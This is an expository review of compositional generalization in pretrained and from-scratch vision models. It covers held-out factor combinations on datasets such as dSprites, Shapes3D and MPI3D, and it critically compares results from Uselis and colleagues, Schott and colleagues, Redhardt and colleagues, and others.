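# Compositional generalization of pretrained vision models

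## Image factors, pretrained encoders and held-out combinations

Suppose a researcher trains an image classifier to label colour and shape using only pictures of red squares and blue circles, and then gives it a picture of a blue square. If the classifier answers "blue" and "square", it has generalized compositionally, because it has correctly labelled familiar attributes in a combination that did not appear in its training pictures.

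Compositional generalization matters because no dataset contains every combination of attributes that images can have, so a model has to handle combinations it wasn't trained on. Six attributes with ten settings each give a million combinations, and each further attribute multiplies that number.

In the example of red squares and blue circles, colour and shape go together perfectly in the training images. A model can label all of those images correctly by ignoring shape and calling anything red a square and anything blue a circle, but it will then get the blue square wrong. Because this rule fits every training label, whether a model learns it or a better one depends on something else, such as the model's architecture or what it learned earlier from other images. Much of the research therefore studies networks pretrained on millions or billions of other images and compares them with networks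 trained from scratch, meaning from random initial weights on only the benchmark's training images.

### Terms

A factor is one controlled attribute of an image, such as colour, shape or size (many papers write "concept" or "factor of variation"). Each setting of a factor is a factor value. A combination picks one value for every factor under study, so "red heart" is a combination if the factors are colour and shape. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) write the set of all combinations as a product, C = C₁ × C₂ × …, with one set of values per factor. They study two factors at a time and let the rest vary freely without labels. A held-out combination is absent from the labelled training set, although each of its values appears there in other combinations. Coverage is the share of all combinations that appear in the training set.

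An encoder is a network f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x), called the embedding. Researchers usually freeze a pretrained encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train a small classifier, called a readout or probe, to predict a factor from the embeddings. A linear readout has a weight vector w and a number b for each value of the factor, and it predicts the value with the highest w · z + b. A non-linear readout adds one or more hidden layers between the embedding and the output. Uselis and colleagues tried readouts with no hidden layer, one hidden layer of 512 units, and two hidden layers.

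Compositional generalization, stated in these terms, is correct recognition of each factor's value on held-out combinations. Two measurements use the same equipment and are easy to mix up. Decodability is how well a readout does when the researcher fitted it on examples of all combinations. Transfer is how well a readout fitted on some combinations does on the others. An encoder may separate squares from circles cleanly in every colour, and so score high on decodability, while a boundary fitted on red squares and blue circles alone still puts the blue square on the wrong side. (Transfer comes easily if embeddings have additive structure, meaning that each is the sum of one vector per factor value.)

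"Held out" refers only to the labelled examples. The encoder's pretraining images may well have included blue squares.

### The encoders and what their training rewards

The oldest kind of encoder in these comparisons learns from category labels. One example, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network whose embedding has 2,048 numbers. Its ImageNet version was trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs, a figure cited in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Training rewards only a higher probability for the correct category out of a thousand, so a car's colour is useful only as far as it helps distinguish cars from other things. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) object in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that such labels often reduce the rich content of an image to a single category from a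 fixed list.

Caron and colleagues' own method, DINO, trains a student network without labels to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same image. The teacher receives two large crops, the student receives those and several small ones, and the loss is the cross-entropy between their outputs. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The two networks could match by giving the same output for every image, so DINO re-centres and sharpens the teacher's output at each step to prevent this.

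DINO's training also jitters colours and blurs the crops, so it rewards an output that stays the same when the colour shifts or when half the object drops out of the frame. This may remove some information about colour and position from the embedding, but perhaps only a little, because the loss is applied to the output of a projection head that users discard, and the embedding comes from the layers beneath it. Caron and colleagues trained both vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, and a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 allows a comparison of training with labels and self-supervision on the same architecture.

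DINOv2 applied the same idea to diverse, curated data and models of up to a billion parameters, according to *GramLoop* (2026), a paper on dense prediction. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled up to 7 billion parameters. The pretraining set holds 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images. At this scale, the features of individual patches got worse over long training runs. Siméoni and colleagues countered this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities among the student's patches close to those among a teacher's. This mainly helps tasks such as segmentation, where each patch needs its own description. Siméoni and colleagues report results comparable to those of CLIP's descendants on tasks that use one vector for the whole image, as nearly all work on held-out combinations does.

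CLIP, the method of Radford and colleagues, learns from captions. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on batches of image-caption pairs. Write xᵢ for the embedding of image i and yⱼ for that of caption j, both scaled to length one. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(t xᵢ · yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ · yⱼ) ],

where t is a learned scale and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption over all images. Training thus rewards whatever helps to pick an image's own caption out of the batch. Colour counts if people mention it in captions and if it tells this image apart from its neighbours.

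In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) introduce SigLIP, which classifies each image-caption pair in a batch separately as a match or a mismatch. It models the probability of a match as σ(t xᵢ · yⱼ + b), where σ is the logistic function. Because a batch of N pairs gives N matches and N² − N mismatches, they start b at −10 so that the model initially favours "mismatch". The new loss did better than CLIP's at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the gap closed above that. For image factors, the two losses reward much the same thing, which is agreement with what people write about pictures. Siméoni and colleagues report that the later SigLIP 2 was trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs.

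### Text prompts as classifier weights

CLIP's text encoder can provide a readout without any labelled images. To recognize colours, one writes a prompt for each ("a photo of a red object", "a photo of a blue object" and so on), and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector w. One then computes w · z for each prompt, where z is the embedding of the image, and picks the colour with the highest score. This is a linear readout in the sense given above, with b = 0 and weights that come from sentences instead of the usual labelled embeddings.

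SigLIP works the same way. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users typically convert SigLIP's scores into probabilities over the candidate classes with a softmax, even though the model was trained with a sigmoid loss. The scale and bias are the same for every candidate, so softmax and sigmoid give the highest probability to the same class.

A prompt for "square" is one fixed vector. It has to score higher than the prompt for "circle" on red squares, blue squares, and squares in colours that rarely appear with squares in captioned images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) start from this requirement in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They reason that captions usually mention only part of an image, so training already requires one set of text vectors to work whatever else the image contains.

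ImageNet ResNets and DINO encoders are pretrained without a text encoder, although Siméoni and colleagues aligned DINOv3 with text in a separate step after pretraining. To compare all the families, researchers need readouts fitted on labelled embeddings. Uselis and colleagues (2025) used such readouts for CLIP too, reasoning that this gives a model its best chance.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets. Four of them have many factors and contain an image for every combination of factor values. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes three of these, dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. The fourth, PUG: Animals, comes from *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) and was rendered with the Unreal game engine. The last column of the table gives the pair of factors that Uselis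 and colleagues chose in 2025.

| Dataset | Content | Factors (number of values) | Images | Pair in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Flat white shapes on black | Shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), x-position (32), y-position (32) | 737,280 | Scale, orientation (6 each) |
| Shapes3D | Rendered object in a coloured room | Floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), object type (4), viewing angle (15) | 480,000 | Size, object colour (8 each) |
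| MPI3D | Photographs of an object on a robot finger | Colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), x-axis (40), y-axis (40) | 1,036,800 | Shape, colour (number varies) |
| PUG: Animals | Photorealistic animals in scenes | Animal (70), background (64), size (3), texture (4), camera orientation (4) | 215,040 | Animal, background (60 each) |

The other two datasets are simpler. Colored-MNIST consists of handwritten digits in different colours, and Uselis and colleagues (2025) used ten digits and ten colours. They also created FunnySprites, or FSprites, which has 14 abstract shapes, each traced through 5 to 15 points on a grid of 128 by 128 pixels. Their overview of the datasets pairs shape with colour, but the printed examples pair shape with orientation. They wanted shapes that are hard to tell apart and have no symmetries. In dSprites, a square looks the same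 after a 90-degree turn, so no model can identify its orientation, and they kept only the heart from that dataset to avoid this problem. Schott and colleagues found that the same ambiguity had limited the best models to scores of roughly 70 to 95% on an ordinary random split, and that restricting the angles brought most models close to 100%.

Researchers use artificial images because the factors in photographs tend to vary together. Photographs of camels usually show them on sand, and a photograph of a camel in a kitchen will also differ from the others in lighting, pose, camera and breed. NICO++ sorts real photographs by object and context, but Bordes and colleagues point out that the background is different in every picture, so nobody can tell whether the context or the particular object made a model fail. PUG: Animals uses the same 3D model for the elephant on the road and the elephant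 in the museum, so if a network recognizes the first and misses the second, the background is the cause. Because the grid is complete, a researcher can also remove any combination from training and still have plenty of images to test it on.

The drawback of this control is that the images can be unlike those an encoder was trained on. An encoder pretrained on photographs has probably seen few white hearts on a black background, so a poor score there might have nothing to do with combinations. Decodability is the natural check because it shows whether the embedding distinguishes the values at all. MPI3D also helps because it has both photographs and renderings of the same scenes. Schott and colleagues' models scored almost the same on both, so photographic pixels do not seem to be what makes that dataset harder than the other two. PUG is realistic but has few images per combination. Each pair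 of animal and background has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 of them. With three animals, three backgrounds and one background per animal, there are 144 training images, and the 2025 study left PUG out of its experiment at that size because there was too little data.

### Three ways of holding combinations out

The most regular design is the cyclic grid of Uselis and colleagues (2025), which they call the (n, k) framework. Two factors have n values each, which makes n² combinations. Number the values from 0 to n − 1. For value i of the first factor, the training set contains the second factor's values i, i + 1 and so on up to i + k − 1, starting again from 0 after n − 1. Every value of either factor then occurs in exactly k training combinations. Training covers nk combinations, n(n − k) remain for the test, and coverage is k/n. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2 the grid looks like this:

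| | Square | Circle | Star | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | held out | held out |
| Blue | held out | seen | seen | held out |
| Green | held out | held out | seen | seen |
| Yellow | seen | held out | held out | seen |

With n = 4 and k = 2, training includes 8 of the 16 combinations, so coverage is 50%. Random guessing gets each factor right with probability 1/n, which is 25% here. With n = 10 and k = 2, training includes 20 of the 100 combinations, so coverage is 20% and chance accuracy is 10%. For each training combination, the researchers sample images evenly across the remaining factors, such as position. They report accuracy averaged over the two factors.

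The red squares and blue circles in the opening example are the case n = 2, k = 1. Coverage is also 50% there, but colour alone determines the shape. When k = 2, red appears with both squares and circles, so colour no longer determines the shape, and the labels give the model some reason to look at shape.

In this design, accuracy on a single factor can fall below chance. For example, a model might identify colour perfectly but always choose between the two shapes that appeared with that colour in training. It could be right on every training image, but on held-out combinations its shape accuracy would be zero and its average over both factors would be 50%. At n = 10, an average of 50% is five times chance, but it may combine perfect accuracy on one factor with zero accuracy on the other.

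Raising n also puts the values closer together, because the 2025 study spaces the n chosen values evenly over those available. Six orientations out of 40, for example, lie closer together than three. A larger n therefore makes the training data more varied and also requires finer distinctions in the test.

Schott and colleagues instead hold out a large corner of the grid. On MPI3D, an image goes into training if its x-axis value, its y-axis value or both are among the first six of 40. The remaining images, (34/40)² or 72% of the total, form the test set, so the training region is L-shaped. Training covers some values more fully than others, since the first six x-values occur with every y-value, whereas x = 20 occurs only with the first six y-values. The models predict each factor as a number, and the score is R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts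 the average.

The third design trains on a random subset of either individual images or whole combinations of factor values. Schott and colleagues draw about 30% of individual images. In dSprites each pair of scale and orientation has 3,072 images, so about 900 of these land in training and no pair is held out. They rightly use this split as a baseline without any shift between training and test. Drawing whole combinations at random does hold some out, but it can also leave individual values out of training. If one picks 20 cells from a ten-by-ten grid, each value has a nearly 10% chance of being left out, and on average about two of the 20 values are. Uselis and colleagues (2026) mention a design by Mahajan and colleagues that rules out such draws by admitting only training sets in which every value occurs. For their own theory, Uselis and colleagues also consider a very sparse design with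 one starting combination and, for each factor, one more that differs from it only in that factor. With three two-valued factors, that is four combinations out of eight.

### New combinations and new values

A test no longer measures composition if it includes a value that never occurs in training. Schott and colleagues distinguish two such cases, interpolation and extrapolation. In dSprites, for example, there are six sizes, numbered 0 to 5. Their interpolation split leaves sizes 1 and 4 out of training, so the test includes sizes between familiar ones. Their extrapolation split leaves out sizes 4 and 5, so the test includes sizes beyond the training range.

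An ordinary classifier cannot interpolate or extrapolate to held-out factor values, because it has one output per value and the output for a held-out value, such as size 5, never receives an example. This is one reason to predict factors as numbers. Interpolation and extrapolation can also only be tested on factors with a natural order. There is no shape halfway between a square and a heart, so Schott and colleagues never hold out a shape. Tests of composition can use unordered factors as well. The typical errors also differ. On extrapolated values, their models mostly gave answers pulled towards the average of the training range, an error that is only possible on an ordered scale.

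When a model does not have to name a factor, a familiar value of that factor in a new combination is not always easier than a wholly new value. Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognize the animals in PUG on 50 of the 64 backgrounds, and it reached about 80% accuracy on the other 14. They then trained it with some of the animals on all 64 backgrounds, so that the 14 backgrounds were new only in combination with the remaining animals. Accuracy fell. The same change raised accuracy when they varied textures instead of backgrounds. Perhaps the extra backgrounds became a clue to the few animals that had appeared on them, much as red was a clue to squares.

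### Scores from different designs

Figures for "accuracy on unseen combinations" from different papers can't be used directly to rank models, because they don't measure the same thing. An accuracy of 50% is twice chance at n = 4 but five times chance at n = 10. An R² of 0.5 is not comparable to either, because R² gives most of the credit for predicting size 4 when the truth is 5, while accuracy gives none.

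Held-out "combinations" differ in how many factors they involve and which ones. On dSprites, Schott and colleagues' held-out corner involves three factors, orientation and the two positions, and an image enters training if any of the three has a low value. The pair x = 20, y = 20 therefore appears in training at orientations 0 to 3. Every other pair of values also appears in training, so the test holds out only triples. On Shapes3D the corner involves four factors, and every triple occurs in training. On MPI3D it involves two, so the test holds out pairs of positions. Uselis and colleagues (2025) hold out pairs of shape and colour on the same dataset, so two papers can both report on "composition" on MPI3D without sharing a held-out pair.

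Uselis and colleagues (2026) describe the training sets of Schott and colleagues' benchmark as random samples covering 70% of all combinations. But Schott and colleagues put about 30% in training, as the excluded values they list confirm. The 70% may come from their table of percentages, which has the training and test headings swapped.

The studies also differ in ways unrelated to the grid. The 2025 study openly uses test accuracy to choose the best point in training. This shows what a model could do at best, but it makes the scores optimistic compared with those from studies that don't do this. The 2025 study also keeps pretrained encoders frozen, while Schott and colleagues retrain all the weights. The trustworthy comparisons are mostly within a single study, where a pretrained encoder and a network trained from scratch are tested on the same held-out cells and scored the same way.

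## Networks trained from scratch on part of the combinations

Measuring what pretraining adds requires a baseline from a comparable network without it. For this baseline, Uselis and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, with one shared body and a linear head for each of the two factors. They trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 64 images and used the held-out combinations to choose the best epoch, so that a failure would be hard to attribute to the set-up.

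### Three digits in three colours

At n = 3 and k = 2, training includes six of the nine combinations. The network labelled these almost perfectly on every dataset. On the three held-out combinations, its accuracy on the digits of Colored-MNIST fell by about 78 points. Yet every dataset also had a factor that came through well. Orientation in FunnySprites lost only 3 points, and object colour in Shapes3D, which did worst among these easier factors, lost 17. (The orientation score suggests that the FunnySprites experiments paired shape with orientation, as the printed examples do.)

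A loss of 78 points leaves digit accuracy at about 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. As in the earlier example with colours and shapes, a network can fall below chance by learning a separate rule for each colour that chooses only between the digits that appeared with that colour. Suppose the digits are 0, 3 and 6, and that in training red appears with 0 and 3, green with 3 and 6, and blue with 6 and 0. Colour alone then raises the chance of guessing the digit in training from a third to a half, but it rules out the correct digit for the held-out red 6, green 0 and blue 3.

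The grid is symmetric, so each digit also rules out a colour, and colour accuracy could have collapsed in the same way. It didn't, probably because colour is so easy to read from the pixels. Once the colour head makes no errors on the training images, using the digit can't improve its accuracy on them. The digit head takes longer to learn handwriting, and until it does, it can use colour to reduce its training errors.

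Earlier work on shortcuts supports this explanation. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that networks picked up some cues before others even when all the cues predicted the training labels equally well. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the order from that work as colour, scale, shape, then orientation, regardless of architecture and training algorithm. The proposed reason is that a model needs fewer parameters to fit labels that depend on colour.

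FunnySprites doesn't fit that order, since orientation comes last in the order but survived almost intact. But Uselis and colleagues designed the shapes in FunnySprites to be hard to tell apart, while three evenly spaced orientations are easy to distinguish. So which factor survives seems to depend more on how different its particular values look than on what kind of factor it is.

Even a model that uses both factors, rather than a shortcut, can fail on new combinations. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) analyses kernel models, which fit weights on fixed features. Suppose the correct output is a sum, f₁(colour) + f₂(digit), and some features respond only to one particular pair, such as red 3. A kernel model fits the training data with the smallest possible weights, which tends to put some weight on every useful feature, including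 those for pairs. Training never sets the weight of a held-out pair's own feature, so the output for that pair lacks that feature's contribution. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a "memorization leak". A ResNet's features change during training, so the result is only suggestive for ResNets.

### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues tested whether more images of the same combinations would improve accuracy on held-out combinations. They trained on 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images from Shapes3D and Colored-MNIST, and on up to 120,000 from dSprites and FunnySprites. With four times as many images, it was still 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on seen combinations. They conclude that the amount of data has little effect and that its diversity matters.

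But they give this experiment's setting as n = 3 and k = 1, and the test can't support the conclusion when k = 1. Each colour then appears with exactly one digit, as with the red squares and blue circles, so the colour and digit heads train on identical targets. If the heads also give the same answer on a held-out image, at most one of them can be right, and the average accuracy over the two factors can't exceed 50%. Training on more images wouldn't change this, because they would all pair colours and digits in the same way.

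The value k = 1 may be a misprint for k = 2. Uselis and colleagues describe 30,000 as the largest number of distinct images available for these combinations. Shapes3D has 6,000 images for each pair of size and object colour, so the three pairs at k = 1 would supply only 18,000, while the six pairs at k = 2 would supply 36,000. The size of the drops, however, is evidence against a misprint. At k = 2 the easier factor lost at most 17 points, so if the drops are averages over both factors, like most scores in the study, they couldn't have been more than about 59, which is below the reported 60 to 80. dSprites contains only 1,024 hearts for each pair of scale and orientation, so the training set of 120,000 dSprites images must have consisted mostly of repeats unless the researchers rendered new ones.

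The researchers got better evidence by repeating the experiment on MPI3D, the dataset of photographs. They used three shapes, three colours and k = 2, so that colour no longer determined shape. MPI3D also has 28,800 images for every pair of shape and colour, which left room to add new ones. Accuracy on held-out combinations still did not improve with more images, but it did improve with more values or combinations.

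In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated the two quantities more cleanly by varying coverage and the number of images per combination independently. They trained diffusion models, which generate images instead of recognizing them, from scratch on simple rendered objects, including ones in four shapes and eight colours. Models with high coverage and few images per combination did better on new combinations than models with low coverage and many images per combination. A generator's task differs from a classifier's because it receives the requested colour and shape as labels and doesn't have to find them in an image. The result still agrees with the earlier one, and the design avoids the k = 1 problem.

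Uselis and colleagues added diversity in several ways, and all of them helped:

- They increased n and set k to n − 1, so that each value missed only one partner, while the total number of images stayed the same. Coverage also rises here, from 67% at n = 3 to 90% at n = 10.
- They fixed n at its maximum and increased k, which raises coverage directly.
- They fixed k and increased n. Coverage then falls. At k = 2 it goes from 67% with three values to 20% with ten, yet accuracy on held-out combinations rose on all four datasets they tried.

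The result with k fixed, reported only in an appendix, shows that the share of combinations in training can't be the whole explanation. The number of distinct combinations does rise in that experiment, from 6 to 20. With more values, separate rules for each colour may be a less convenient way to fit the training set, though Uselis and colleagues didn't test this.

### Three phases as coverage grows

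To find out what changes inside the networks, Uselis and colleagues collected embeddings for 100 images of every combination, seen and held out, from Colored-MNIST, FunnySprites, Shapes3D and PUG. They measured decodability with linear readouts. They also measured how closely each embedding matches a sum of factor vectors (R², where 1 is an exact match) and the cosine between the vectors of different factors, where 0 means a right angle. They describe three phases:

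| Coverage | Decodability | Accuracy on held-out combinations | Additive structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Factors entangled |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60 to 80% | Beginning to appear |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8, cosine below 0.1 |

In the low-coverage phase, the network relies on cues that don't carry over to new combinations. In the middle phase, its features are decodable but only weakly additive, and in the high-coverage phase they become strongly additive.

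These thresholds are approximate, and the change is probably gradual. In their summary of the same results, Uselis and colleagues start the middle phase at 10% instead of 25%, put the cosine below 0.2 instead of 0.1, and say the middle phase has no additive structure.

The lowest phase also partly repeats the k = 1 problem. With ten digits and ten colours, 10% coverage means one colour per digit. With the 14 values of FunnySprites, anything below 10% means k = 1, and Shapes3D, with eight values, can't go below 12.5%. Only PUG, with 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, can have several combinations per value at such low coverage. Poor results in this phase are therefore to be expected for the smaller grids, because the labels can't distinguish the factors.

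The middle phase is more informative because it shows a gap between decodability and transfer. The embedding of a red 6 contains the information that it's a 6, even where the network's own head misclassifies the digit. *Beyond Decodability* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, reported this gap as its main finding about networks trained from scratch.

An accuracy of 60 to 80% can also include poor performance on one factor, because it's an average over two. If accuracy on the easier factor is 100%, accuracy on the harder one is only 20 to 60%.

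Additive structure and accuracy rise together at high coverage. Uselis and colleagues didn't vary the structure while keeping coverage fixed, so the extra combinations could be producing both without one causing the other.

### Other architectures

A ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and perhaps another architecture would combine factors better. Uselis and colleagues also trained vision transformers (ViTs) from scratch, and tried different patch sizes, depths, widths, numbers of attention heads and learning rates. Both architectures reached about 99.7% on seen combinations. Their accuracies on held-out ones were as follows:

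| Dataset | Combinations per value (k of n) | Training images | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Colored-MNIST | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | – | 57.3% |

Uselis and colleagues write that the ResNet-50 was consistently better than the ViT on held-out combinations, but the ViT was 5 points ahead on Colored-MNIST at 40% coverage. The ResNet-50 had a large lead only on FunnySprites. It reached just 80% there, even though training left out only one combination for each value. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee success when the values are hard to tell apart.

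In the last row, doubling the number of FunnySprites images lowered the ViT's accuracy from 66.0% to 57.3%, though this is only one comparison. At k = 13 the two factors are nearly independent in the training set, so confounding can't explain why more images didn't help.

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, with more than 5,000 training runs on six datasets, including dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. They tested multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks), convolutional networks and transformers. Some models started from ImageNet weights, so not all were trained from scratch. They chose each model's best version using a tenth of the training data instead of the held-out combinations, which removes the main source of upward bias in the results of the 2025 study by Uselis and colleagues.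 An answer counted as correct only if every factor was right.

Camposampiero and colleagues varied how much the held-out combinations resemble the training ones, while always holding out about 60% of combinations. Their index c is the smallest number of factor values that any held-out combination shares with its closest training combination. With five factors, c = 4 means that every held-out combination differs from some training combination in a single factor. At c = 1, some held-out combinations share only one value with their closest training combination. Almost every model was perfect on seen combinations, and none generalized to entirely new values (c = 0). Between these extremes, accuracy mostly fell as c fell.

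This makes the grids of Uselis and colleagues among the stricter tests. With two factors, c = 1 is the only possible test of composition, and a network that has memorized pairs of values can't reuse any of them. It can reuse them when tested on held-out triples, because all the pairs may have occurred in training. The drops at n = 3 should therefore not be taken as typical of tests with more factors and higher c.

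### Scaling the number of combinations

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, find that scaling up the data and the model is enough for ordinary networks to generalize compositionally. This seems to be the opposite of what Uselis and colleagues conclude.

In their main experiment, which doesn't use images, Redhardt and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on some tasks and tested it on others. Each task is a weighted sum of up to K modules from a stock of M. A module is a matrix of weights, and the weighted sum defines a small network that turns an input x into an output. The perceptron receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce the same output as the small network.

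Redhardt and colleagues held out as many as 99.9% of the tasks. As they increased the number of modules (M) or the number each task could combine (K), the number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 on held-out tasks grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better, even though they can memorize more. Their proposed explanation is that, for a large family of tasks, the general solution is far smaller than the memorized one. The number of tasks grows as M to the power K, so memorizing them all takes exponentially more capacity as K rises. They prove that a multilayer perceptron can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M, but they don't prove that training will find this solution.

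Much of the conflict with Uselis and colleagues comes from different uses of the word "data". Redhardt and colleagues scale the number of distinct tasks, which corresponds to adding combinations, whereas the disputed experiment at n = 3 added images of the same combinations. Both groups find that adding combinations improves compositional generalization.

They also agree about k = 1. Redhardt and colleagues require that the training tasks be connected, meaning that a chain of tasks links any two of them, with each task sharing a module with the next. When they divided the modules into two groups and never mixed the groups in training, generalization failed. They show that no learner can be guaranteed to generalize in that case, because two different families of tasks can be identical on every training task and still differ on the held-out ones. A cyclic grid at k = 1 is disconnected in the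 same way, because red 0, green 3 and blue 6 share no values. At k = 2 the six combinations form a ring in which each shares a value with its neighbours, but digit accuracy at n = 3 was still below chance, so connection alone evidently isn't enough for an image network.

The two groups' results on internal structure also appear to conflict only because they fitted their linear readouts on different data. Redhardt and colleagues report that the linear decodability of a task's modules correlates with success on new tasks, whereas Uselis and colleagues find fully decodable features in networks that fail. Redhardt and colleagues fitted their readouts on training tasks and scored them on held-out ones, so they measured transfer, while Uselis and colleagues fitted theirs on all combinations.

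Researchers disagree about how much coverage a network needs. Uselis and colleagues find strong additive structure only above about 75%, but Redhardt and colleagues get good results from a small percentage of the tasks when the family is large enough. The 75% figure is probably due to the small grids used, most of which have 8 to 14 values per factor. In the appendix result at fixed k, accuracy rose while coverage fell, which supports this reading.

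However, the networks of Redhardt and colleagues had an easier task in one respect, because they received a description of the task as input, while an image classifier has to extract shape and colour from pixels. R² on held-out tasks was 0.95 even when Redhardt and colleagues scrambled the descriptions with an invertible neural network, and 0.97 when they replaced them with a few worked examples. But even a scrambled description keeps all the information about the task and contains little else, whereas a photograph also varies in position, lighting and background. Neither group trained an image classifier on a few per cent of a grid with many factors, which would test more directly whether the required share shrinks for vision as well.

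## Pretrained encoders compared with networks trained from scratch

Networks trained from scratch often predict one factor from another when the two are correlated in the training images. A pretrained encoder has already processed many images in which colour and shape varied more freely, so it should generalize better to held-out combinations. It usually does, but the advantage ranges from none to very large, depending on the factor, the coverage of combinations in the training images, and how researchers use the encoder.

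### Fine-tuned ImageNet networks

In an early comparison, Schott and colleagues found little benefit from pretraining. They used a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, and a DenseNet (another convolutional network) pretrained on the standard ImageNet. They replaced the last layer of each network and trained the whole network for 50,000 steps on about 30% of a dataset's images. They also trained the same architectures from random weights for 500,000 steps. The table gives R² on held-out combinations, multiplied by 100, first for the networks trained from scratch and then for the pretrained ones.

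| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 56.5 → 49.7 | 56.8 → 43.0 | 65.4 → 60.8 |
| Shapes3D | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 99.3 → 100 |
| MPI3D, photographs | 26.3 → 23.8 | 26.1 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 49.0 |
| MPI3D, renderings | 23.4 → 27.7 | 19.7 → 39.2 | 33.2 → 41.8 |

Pretraining lowered all three scores on dSprites. On Shapes3D, scores were already close to the maximum without it. Pretraining helped the ResNet-101 and the DenseNet on the MPI3D photographs, but a small network with rotational symmetry built into its filters, trained from scratch, scored 45.9 on those photographs, higher than either pretrained ResNet.

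Pretraining didn't help on dSprites, perhaps because its flat white shapes look very different from ImageNet photographs. Ambiguous orientations don't fully explain this. When Schott and colleagues restricted the angles to remove the ambiguity, pretraining still lowered the ResNet-50's score from 81.0 to 55.8, though it left the DenseNet's at 97.6.

The choice of factors matters too. The held-out combinations in MPI3D are pairs of positions, and learning ImageNet categories does little to train a network to encode exactly where an object is. These scores therefore don't show whether pretraining helps with pairs such as colour and shape.

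On the MPI3D photographs, pretraining helped more with new factor values than with new combinations. It raised the ResNet-50's score on extrapolation from 22.0 to 54.1 and on interpolation from 29.4 to 43.6, while the score on held-out combinations fell slightly. The gain on extrapolation disappeared for both ResNets on the rendered scenes, so it may depend on how closely the images resemble those in ImageNet. Fine-tuning was also sometimes unstable. On an ordinary random split of the photographs, the pretrained DenseNet averaged 44.0 with a spread of 79.0 across runs, whereas the same network trained from scratch scored 100.

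### Objects in unusual settings

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) tested eleven pretrained models in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*. These included CLIP, MAE (which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image), SimCLR (which learns to match altered copies of the same image), and ResNets and vision transformers trained with labels. The researchers placed 3D objects from 54 classes in front of photographic backgrounds. They could vary each object's pose, position and size, the background, and the colour of the light.

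In the main test, every training image showed its object in a standard setting. The researchers then changed one factor to a value absent from training and measured how far classification accuracy fell on new objects. With linear readouts on frozen embeddings, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points for pose, 26 for background and 23 for size, but only 6 for position and 2 for lighting colour. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models handle the last two better because editing pixels can easily imitate a shift in position or colour, while a new pose requires turning the object itself.

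These drops concern new factor values, so they don't measure compositional generalization. A small drop can also be misleading, because a weak model has little accuracy to lose. MAE had the smallest average drop, at 7 points, but it identified only 21% of the objects correctly in the standard setting. CLIP lost 19 points from a starting accuracy of 72%.

A later experiment in the same study comes much closer to a test of held-out combinations. Ibrahim and colleagues varied one factor for half of the objects in each of 27 classes, and always showed the other 27 classes in the standard setting. The models therefore saw unusual poses, for example, but only with certain classes. After fine-tuning, the gap between the two groups of classes averaged 50 points and was at least 45 for each of the eleven models. For position it was 46 points, although a new position had caused a drop of only about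 6 points when training didn't vary any class. Fine-tuning probably turned unusual positions into a cue for the classes that had appeared in them, much as new backgrounds seem to have become a cue for particular animals in Bordes and colleagues' experiment on PUG.

Pretraining evidently didn't prevent this. It may have reduced it, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train any network from scratch for comparison.

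### Readouts on frozen encoders

Uselis and colleagues (2025) used their cyclic grids to compare four frozen pretrained encoders with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. They fitted readouts on the seen combinations and tested them on the held-out ones. The encoders were a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, and two large vision transformers of the same design (ViT-L), one from DINOv2 and one from CLIP. With scores combined across datasets, all four did better than the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and the two transformers did best. Every encoder also improved as the number of combinations per value rose. Uselis and colleagues conclude that pretraining is no substitute for diverse combinations in the labelled data.

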